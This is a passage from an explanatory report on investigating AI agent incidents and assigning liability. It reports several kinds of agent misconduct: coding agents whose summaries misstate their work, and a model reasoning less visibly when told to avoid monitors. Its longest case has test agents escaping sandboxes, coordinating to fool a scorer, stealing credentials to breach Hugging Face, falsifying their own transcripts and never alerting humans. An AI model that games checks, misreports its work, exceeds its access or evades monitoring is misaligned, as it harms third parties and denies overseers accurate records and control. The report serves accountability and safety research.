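METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, argued in 2025 that traces are more useful than these results make them look. It gave models clues to questions that they could not otherwise answer. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report*, when a model needed to write out its working to use a clue, its trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that it was using one. A calculation that a model can't do without writing is harder to leave out of the trace than a professor's answer, which the model can adopt without any working.

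If METR is right, traces should explain some accidents better than others. The agent at PocketOS had to connect a credential error, a token in an unrelated file and a command to Railway, and it may well have needed to write some of that down. The booking company's agent only had to assume that a name was accurate. Even a detailed trace may show how an agent carried out a deletion but not why it chose to delete something instead of asking.

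METR's finding may not hold for the newest models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning trace and is less likely to include "incriminating information" there. In the model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

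OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid its monitors. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. A database-cleaning agent isn't told to hide anything, so the tests don't show that its trace would be misleading. But they do make it riskier to treat a trace that never mentions a danger as evidence that the agent was unaware of it. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its trace.

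Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design that sends the model's internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work without writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts feared other companies would extend the technique until people could not read a model's reasoning steps at all, though they did not necessarily think it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. A company that relies on reasoning traces in its postmortems could therefore find them less useful after a routine change of model.

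### Predicting what the model would do next

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations on the premise that a faithful one should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. The researchers asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, yes-or-no questions about short profiles, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted how each model would answer for a slightly different profile, first without its explanation and then with it.

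Suppose the predictors get 80 answers out of 100 right without the explanation and 86 with it. The explanation has removed six of their 20 mistakes, or 30%. The actual reductions ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even a stronger model. This is evidence that an agent's explanation contains something an outsider couldn't have written from the transcript.

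But 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one question, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that it would not intervene because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Its stated principle was respectable, but it could not have decided both cases, since the numbers were equal in each.

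The booking company could test its agent's reply in the same way. If the name misled the agent, a different name should have led to a different result. Engineers could set up a copy of the system with the same model version and instructions, then give the agent the same job twenty times with the database called "bookings-old" and twenty times with it called "bookings-live". They would need repeated runs because a model's choices vary from run to run. If the agent deletes "bookings-live" about as often as "bookings-old", the name made little difference. A difference would show only what the agent tends to do, but it would still be better evidence than the reply.

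Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a model's explanation can be useful even if its faithfulness is questionable. The PocketOS confession is an example. It raised the question of whether other environments shared the volume, and engineers could check for that and fix it regardless of why the agent had deleted the volume.

### What agents leave out of their reports

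When a coding agent finishes a job, it writes a summary of what it did, and many developers read little else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these summaries with logs of the agents' actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a summary containing four claims. On average, the summaries referred to about one action in eleven.

A summary has to leave out most of what is in the log. Only 0.3% of the actions in these sessions looked irreversible, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, so a summary could easily cover most of the work and omit the one command that mattered in a postmortem.

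The researchers also found that when an agent departed from its plan, its summary tended to resemble the plan more than the actions. They can't say whether this comes from training or from the way models summarise. Either way, this is awkward for reviewers, because something unplanned probably happened in a session that ended in an accident.

Some summaries also contained claims that the logs did not support. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had searched the test files but never run them. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63. They had picked the 99 from claims that were hard to match automatically, so the rate of unsupported claims across all summaries is probably lower.

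Other studies also describe agents that misreport their work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to recheck every item of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place. In the next message, the developer reported an error caused by a missing database column that the feature needed. Inaccurate reporting of this kind made up 22.58% of the problems found in 20,574 real sessions, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which adds that Anthropic now tests its models for false claims of completion. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reported fixing a database's setup, although its fix used a routine that discarded every database command it received.

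Agents seem more reliable when they admit failure. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents, all nine unsupported reports claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the record. However, the sample is small, and admissions of failure can also be false. Replit's agent wrongly said that the data could not be recovered.

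### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to report their own failures accurately. When a system message asks for a confession, the model writes a separate report after its answer. It lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the original answer, so admitting that it cheated doesn't lower the model's reward. Blameless postmortems rest on similar reasoning, except that an engineer has to trust her employer not to penalize her for what she admits.

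In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although some sentences were the wrong length. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tried it on tests meant to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. That figure seems to count cases in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations it failed to confess would be higher. If the model had broken an instruction in 40 cases out of 100, for example, it would have failed to confess about one violation in nine. OpenAI calls this small-scale work a proof of concept.

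Almost all the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. This seriously limits the usefulness of confessions in a postmortem. The booking company's agent had been told to delete test databases. If its later reply is true, it thought "bookings-old" was one, so in a confession at 14:13, before the first clinic telephoned, it would have reported that it had followed its instructions.

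A trained confession also covers only whether the model broke a rule, which is narrower than what Crane asked. OpenAI suggests looking at the reasoning trace to learn how the model came to act as it did. Crane's agent used an Anthropic model, and he simply asked it what had happened, so OpenAI's accuracy figures don't apply to the reply he got.

### What practitioners want

The people who manage agents inside companies mostly ask for records. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) draws on interviews with ten practitioners and a survey of 370 executives involved in governing AI. Of the executives, 76.1% rated audit trails that trace an agent's "logic and sources" as critical or highly critical, and 80.2% said the same of automated safeguards that block an agent when it breaks company policy. Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software,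 so they have a commercial interest in demand for such tools.

The interviewees also wanted to know the circumstances of an agent's decision, including how the agent had identified itself and which permissions were active. Ordinary logging can supply this if a company sets it up in advance. It can also record an agent's sources by listing the files and pages the agent opened. After Amazon's incident with the outdated wiki, a list like that would have been more useful than asking the tool why it gave bad advice.

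An agent's reasons are harder to establish than its actions. Elsayed and Jones report that practitioners often value decision traces, which combine the agent's reasoning text with the tools it used, above plain logs. They call these traces a "gold-mine" for debugging because they show the reasoning steps behind a decision. The record of tool use is reliable, but the reasoning text may leave out the step that mattered. Researchers also often assume that this text explains the model's behavior. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that used reasoning traces also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Engineers can still get good leads from a trace, as long as they check them.

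### Checking the explanation against the record

| Kind of explanation | What a reviewer may infer | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The agent was working with the facts and options it wrote about before it acted. If it left something out, that thing may still have influenced it. | Whether the trace is complete or a summary. Which files and databases the agent opened. What people had told it. |
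| After-the-fact explanation | There may be a fault where the agent points to one. Its stated motive is a guess that needs testing. | Every claim about what it did, against the log. Every claim about the state of the system, by trying it. The motive, by running the job again with one detail changed. |
| Internal activity | The model processed a particular input in a particular way, as far as the methods can show. | Whether the researchers used the same model version and the same input as in the incident. |

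At the booking company, reviewers would start with the part of the agent's reply that they can check against the log. The agent said it had thought "bookings-old" was a disused copy. If the log shows that the agent had looked inside the database before 14:12 and found appointments from that morning, the reply is probably false. The reply could be true if the agent never looked.

They would then read the trace from before 14:05, when the colleague approved the list. If the agent had written there that the name suggested an old copy, it had that idea before anyone complained. The test with the renamed database could show whether the name affected what the agent did.

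The agent also wrote that it should have checked. No log can confirm this, because it is a judgement about whose job it was to check. The agent might have written the same thing even if the fault lay with the approver, or with the manager who let agents use accounts that could delete live data.

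## What can investigators reconstruct after an incident?

The booking company's reviewers could test the agent's story about "bookings-old" only against records the company was already keeping on the afternoon of the deletion.

### The records a reviewer needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell et al., 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including the model's training data. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a web page with hidden text that hijacks the agent. Cognitive factors are the agent's mistakes in handling the task, such as misunderstanding a request.

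Any of three problems could explain the clinics' loss. The model might delete things too readily, the agent might have followed a note in some file to remove anything marked "old", or it might have misread the name. The developer would have to fix the first problem, and the booking company the other two. Reviewers need about seven kinds of record to tell which problem occurred.

| Record | What it shows at the booking company | What it leaves open |
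|---|---|---|
| Prompts and instructions | What the engineer asked for, and the standing rules from the vendor and the company | Whether the rules affected what the agent did |
| Model version and settings | Which model chose the deletion | Why that model tends to behave as it does |
| Tool calls and results | Each command the agent sent and what came back | What the agent made of the results |
| Permissions | Everything the agent was able to do at 14:12 | Whether anyone meant it to have that access |
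| Approvals | Who agreed to what, and what the screen showed | Whether the approver read it |
| Reasoning trace | Facts and options the agent wrote about before acting | Influences it never mentioned |
| State of the system | That "bookings-old" held live data and the clinics were using it | Whether the agent could have found this out |

To reconstruct an incident, investigators need the results of an agent's commands as much as the commands themselves. Suppose the agent had asked the database system when "bookings-old" last changed, and a fault made the system return "March". A log of commands alone would show that the agent checked and then deleted a live database anyway. A log that included the result would show that the agent had received false information.

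The state of the system is often the hardest thing to recover, because the accident destroys it. Reviewers can't inspect a deleted database, so they would have to work from the previous night's backup and the network's record of which clinics were connected. Repairs can destroy evidence too. Somebody will probably remove the deletion rights from the engineer's account that evening, which is sensible, but unless the company keeps a history of permissions, nobody can later prove what the account could do at 14:12.

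Several organisations hold these records. The vendor may treat its standing instructions to the agent as confidential, and only the model's developer can say whether it changed the model the week of the incident.

### Running the agent again

Engineers usually investigate a software fault by reproducing it, but this often fails with an agent. A model normally picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can lead to different commands. The developer may also have updated or withdrawn the model. The database is gone, and the files the agent read may have changed.

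Small differences also add up. If an agent takes 50 steps and has a 98% chance of repeating its original choice at each one, it has only about a 36% chance of repeating the whole run. Reviewers can keep the replay closer to the original by giving the agent the recorded result of each command instead of running the command again. This works until the agent chooses a command it didn't use the first time, because that command has no recorded result.

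A failed attempt to reproduce the deletion therefore proves little. If the agent deletes the wrong database once in 100 runs, reviewers who run it 20 times have an 82% chance of not seeing it happen. Repeated runs are better for comparing two conditions, as in the test with the renamed database, than for finding out what happened in a particular incident.

### Protecting the record

Several people at the booking company would look better if the log were changed, and the engineer's account might also let the agent edit or delete log files. Tamper-evident storage lets a reviewer detect such changes. One common method gives each log entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes the 14:05 approval, its fingerprint and every later one will no longer match.

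Somebody who controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the company has to keep a copy of the latest one where neither the agent nor the engineers can reach it. Even then, the method shows only that nobody has altered an entry since the system wrote it, not that the entry was true or that the log includes everything that mattered. To check those things, reviewers need a second record from a separate source, such as the clinics' own connection logs.

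### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It ran the agents in environments that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, and it turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. Nearly all of the agents involved used an internal research model, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

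OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives this sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages. Others find such notes and add their own. |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to the package store. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
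| 4–7 July | The store fails under the agents' traffic. Responders find the intrusion and rebuild the store, and the tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems and copy private data and code. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack. |
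| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation and had found the address of OpenAI's package store. The two companies compared records and concluded that they were probably investigating the same attack.

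### Six days on site

OpenAI also let in outside investigators, who describe their work and findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. Both organizations study the risks of advanced AI. The investigators took no fee from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. Over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, they spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

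OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and received about 200 more before they left. They proposed a much broader set, but OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing set because collecting the rest would take substantial time, and invited them back to work on it.

On the second visit, the investigators realised they were probably seeing only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated their check on a larger sample and estimated that they were seeing roughly 30%. It then assembled a much larger set for the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board. They traced 93 to the exact action that had sent them and six more to a particular agent. They concluded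 they now had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It covered 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, and it addressed seven agreed questions. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. It also gave feedback on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

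### Why the agents attacked

About 1,200 agents used the message board during the period, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was to find out how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts for this, so an agent could have submitted such an answer and passed. But the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail the answer, and they hoped that files at Hugging Face would show them how to fool it.

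The agents got this idea partly from the published ExploitGym paper. Their instructions may also have encouraged it, since they told each agent to use one specified weakness and that it would fail if it used any other approach. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how far the prompt's wording contributed to the attack.

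OpenAI gives a different motive. Its report says the agents were looking for solutions online and describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal them. The two reports came out on the same day, and METR had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

Some of the evidence for METR's version doesn't depend on reasoning traces. The message board shows that agents were sharing the method for producing answers before the attack began, and that one agent had confirmed it worked. An agent that can already produce the answer has little reason to steal it, though this doesn't establish what each of the 700 agents was trying to do.

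To work out the agents' motives, the investigators used the reasoning traces of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. They had an AI model label every motive it found in them. It labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as wanting a solution or the records of other attempts. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators say that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the labels carefully. On this evidence, METR's account of the main motive is more convincing, but OpenAI's probably fits a good number of the agents.

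Other conclusions rest almost entirely on the traces. The investigators report that agents often knew the attack was outside their task. One agent noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is strong evidence about that agent, because it wrote this before continuing. The investigators based the general finding on scans of 10 to 30 transcripts.

They also found that agents rarely reasoned about hiding their actions from people, as opposed to the scorer. That finding is weaker, because a trace can leave out things that influenced the agent. There is also some evidence against it, since agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes they submitted to Hugging Face, where an employee might have read them.

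A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human. None of them did so.

### Problems with the evidence

Agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. The investigators learned this only on their third visit. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler falsification. Their search had also missed some known examples, so they expect the true share to be somewhat higher.

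OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means different logs from the transcripts it gave the investigators.

The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the investigators had to estimate the times from clues such as clock readings in the agents' output. Resets of the agents' environments had erased the records of a few per cent of their activity. Early on 12 July many agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack, and the investigators do not know why.

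The copy of the message board dated from 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator access to the store that held it. The investigators found that agents had tried to delete or edit messages, but found no attempt that succeeded. They think it unlikely that anyone had altered the copy in a way that mattered, but they could not rule it out. The investigators could have checked if OpenAI had continuously copied the board's contents to a separate system.

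They also couldn't run the main model again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. That was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous system, but it meant nobody could test how the model would have behaved under different conditions, such as with a different prompt.

The investigators also had far too much to read, as many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. So they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Sol made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. For example, it left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

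Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, the reviewing agent said the first review might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the behaviour.

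Wijk and colleagues write that they cannot rule out that Sol lied to them or deliberately misled them. They noticed no specific case, but they are not confident that they would have. Sol's agents had cooperated with others in work they knew was not allowed. A model from another company would at least have been trained separately. The investigators checked Sol's claims where they could against the excerpts it pointed them to, but they were much less able to check what it had left out.

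The investigators could not have finished the inquiry in six days without an AI model to read the material. Most companies investigating an agent will have far less to read, and the booking company's reviewers could read their single transcript themselves.

### Whom OpenAI holds answerable

In the booking company's case, the vendor, the model developer and the agent's operators could all blame one another. OpenAI was less able to blame others because it had built the models, designed the test environment and run the agents. It accepts that its agents carried out the attack.

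OpenAI's technical report mostly explains the attack by the conditions that led to it, as a blameless postmortem does. It attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent and let some agents work for much longer than its customers' agents can. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round the limits of their environment, and that this behaviour increased during one of the training runs that produced the main model.

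The report describes at least three occasions when staff might have anticipated the later events. Around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June responders established that agents in the ExploitGym run were using the package store as a message board and as a route through the network, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over the store. The leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board or did not see its significance. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

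So some of OpenAI's staff had known about the message board for weeks, but the people in charge had not learned how important it was. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It does not name anyone or say what the on-call staff knew about the earlier sighting in May, whether they told a manager, or who approved the restart. Investigators could trace almost any message on the board to the agent that wrote it, but in its report OpenAI attributes the advice of 27 June only to "the on-call response staff".

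Naming one of the on-call staff could easily have created the sort of scapegoat that Elish described, because they had an ambiguous alert about a kind of behaviour that few people had seen. But OpenAI could have explained the decision without identifying anyone, by stating which role had the authority to stop the run and what information that person had.

OpenAI's plan suggests that this was part of the problem. The company promises to clarify "decision rights", including who may pause or end an activity, and to define when staff must escalate a warning. Staff are now expected to pause the work if monitors flag something severe and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but staff let the run continue after the alert of 27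 June, two weeks before the breach.

The report does not name an owner for any of these repairs. It says an internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board have reviewed the work, and that OpenAI is still examining how it responds to such incidents.

### How independent was the inquiry?

Critics argued that the outside inquiry was not independent because OpenAI had too much control over it. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions, held the data, could remove text, and would decide whether to invite anyone next time. Critics also objected to the small team and the use of Sol. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when the evidence was insufficient, which a company trying to cover something up would have had little reason to do.

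The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, acknowledge part of the criticism. They write that METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging other companies from bringing in outsiders. These concerns influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions, and say that OpenAI was very forthcoming and set a strong precedent.

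The narrow scope seems a more serious problem than the redactions. Three outsiders spent six days studying what the agents did and why, but had no mandate to study what the staff did and why. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of what happened on 27 June.

METR had set out a higher standard on 28 July, the day before the first visit began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The inquiry at OpenAI met this standard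 only in part:

| What METR called for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with some gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for the origin of the behaviour | Out of scope |
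| An assessment of whether the planned remedies would work | Out of scope |

Some critics want inquiries more like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Tempe crash. The board can demand records by law, and the company under investigation cannot edit its findings. METR's fear of discouraging companies would then matter much less, because a company could not avoid an inquiry by declining to invite one.

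## Who answers under law, regulation and contract?

OpenAI set the terms on which outsiders could investigate its agents, but a company in court has less control over how it is investigated. If the dental clinics sued the booking company over their 4,000 lost appointments, a judge could make it hand over its records and pay damages, whatever its own reviewers had concluded. The clinics could not sue the agent, because it is not a legal person, so they would have to find a person or company that owed them a duty. Their chances of winning would depend heavily on whom they sued.

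### The employee

The clinics would be unlikely to sue the engineer who started the agent. Their contract is with her employer, so the company made any promise to keep their bookings safe. Common-law countries such as Britain, Canada and the United States also have a rule called vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for harm that an employee carelessly causes while doing her job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The usual justification is that the employer chose the work and profits from it, and can insure against the risk or build the cost into its prices. The employer can also pay the damages, whereas an engineer probably couldn't cover 300 claims.

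Vicarious liability makes the employer liable, but the employee remains liable too. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords held that a lorry driver who had injured a workmate had to reimburse his employer for the damages. The employer's insurer had brought the claim in the employer's name. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded with someone or acted deliberately. California's Labor Code requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs. In practice, the company nearly always bears the civil cost.

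That protects little beyond the engineer's savings. Her employer can still dismiss her, and in most American states it doesn't have to prove she did anything wrong. In Britain, an employee with enough service can ask a tribunal to decide whether the employer acted reasonably. The booking company's approver would have a good argument before a tribunal if nobody had told him what to check.

Licensing bodies and criminal courts judge the individual's own conduct, even if the employer has paid the victims. A Tennessee jury convicted the nurse RaDonda Vaught over a fatal drug mix-up, and she also lost her licence. Most software engineers need no licence, and a prosecutor would struggle to bring a case over an accidental deletion because computer-crime laws generally require that somebody knew the access was unauthorised. An engineer whose agent contributed to a patient's death could be at greater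 risk of prosecution, since some countries punish gross negligence that kills.

### The employer

Vicarious liability doesn't always cover harm done by an agent, because it depends on an employee having done something wrong. If the engineer and her colleague both behaved sensibly, the company has no employee's fault to answer for, and software can't be at fault in law. The clinics would then have to show that the company itself broke its contract or was careless, which doesn't look hard to argue. They might point out that it let agents use accounts that could delete production data.

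A company might reply that its agent acted on its own. Air Canada tried a similar defence before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could travel first and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's rules, on another page of its website, did not allow this, and it refused to pay him the difference.

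Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. In paragraph 27 of its decision, the tribunal wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission" (Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and Air Canada was responsible for what its website told people. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

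Writers on AI constantly cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, but it supports less than they sometimes suggest. Hedley (2024), introducing the case to an email list for legal scholars, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. It doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned negligent misrepresentation, which, according to the law firm Lerners, required Moffatt to establish that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that he relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. Nobody relied on anything the booking company's agent said before it deleted the database. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had been careless, so the decision doesn't establish that a company must pay for every mistake its software makes.

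California has since put a similar rule into a statute. Assembly Bill 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts notes that the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

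It is narrow because it removes a defence without creating a new duty. The claimant still has to show a breach of contract or of some existing duty. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill sets out one such duty, the state's general rule that people answer for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". Defendants can still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability and, as PolicyRisk notes, point to the fault of other people or companies. A Californian booking company could therefore blame the vendor, and the vendor could blame the booking company's permissions.

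A company can't argue in court that the agent acted alone, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent's action. This may restore part of the forbidden defence, because the evidence for the two claims will often be the same. After the incidents at Replit and PocketOS, though, a company that gives an agent the power to delete production data will find it hard to call a deletion unforeseeable. The argument might work better for a stranger action, such as an agent breaking into another firm's servers when it was meant to be summarising a report.

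The statute's phrase "developed, modified, or used" also covers the whole supply chain, including the model developer, the vendor, the booking company and, on a literal reading, even the engineer.

### The vendor and its terms

Once the booking company has paid the clinics, it may want the money back from the vendor that sold it the agent. Its contract with the vendor will probably stop it from getting much.

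Anthropic sells both a model and a coding agent, Claude Code. In 2025, its standard commercial terms made the customer responsible for judging whether the model's output suited the customer's purpose and where a person should review it. The terms excluded compensation for lost data, profits and business, and limited each side's liability for most other losses to the fees the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Such clauses are common in business software contracts and predate AI agents.

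Suppose the booking company pays its vendor $2,000 a month under similar terms and gives each of the 300 clinics $500 in compensation, for a total of $150,000. Even if the vendor were plainly at fault, the cap would limit the company's claim to $24,000, and the exclusion for lost data might reduce that to nothing. The refund that Replit's chief executive offered Jason Lemkin was roughly the most a customer can expect under such a cap.

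Vendors have a reasonable case for these terms. A company that charges $24,000 a year can't sensibly insure every database its customers own, and it doesn't know what is in them. The customer decides what the agent can reach and how often to make backups. This argument is weaker when the vendor's own design creates the danger, as Replit's shared database did. A vendor that owes at most a refund has less financial reason to fix such a design before it harms someone.

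Large customers can negotiate higher caps, and courts refuse to enforce some exclusions. English judges can strike down an unreasonable exclusion in a company's standard terms, and many American states don't let a business exclude liability for gross negligence. A small firm would have to pay lawyers to find out whether the exclusion in its contract is enforceable. If its own contract with its customers has a similar cap, the dental clinics, which had no say in any of this, would bear most of the loss.

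### Defective products and lost business data

Vendors and model developers can't use contracts to exclude or limit their liability to injured people under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive lets an injured person claim directly from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. The claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused him damage. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product however it is supplied, including over the internet, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A model developer can also be liable if its model is a defective component of the vendor's agent.

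The directive also deals with the difficulty of proving what happened inside a machine. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence and, if it doesn't, presume that the product was defective. A vendor that had let its agent's logs expire might face that presumption. A vendor also can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if one of its own software updates caused it. This matters for agents because a vendor can replace the underlying model overnight.

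But the directive does not cover a business's lost data. Only individuals can claim, so neither the booking company nor a clinic that is a company could use it. It also covers destroyed or corrupted data only if nobody used the data professionally, which excludes the appointment calendar of a dentist who runs a clinic in her own name. The car-rental customers who turned up after the PocketOS deletion lost time and perhaps money, but the directive doesn't compensate people for that alone. It would help someone whose agent wiped the family photographs from her laptop, or someone physically injured by a defective system.

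Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported that, as of June, ten countries had published draft laws and only Hungary had adopted one. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland's government expected to meet the deadline but had not published a draft. Delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has turned it into law.

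The proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over harm from AI, might have helped businesses more, because companies as well as individuals could have used it. The European Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) explains in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, and left such claims to each country's existing law. Britain is further behind, as its Law Commission only proposed bringing software and AI under strict product liability on 8 October 2026 and doesn't expect to report until late 2027.

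### What the EU AI Act requires

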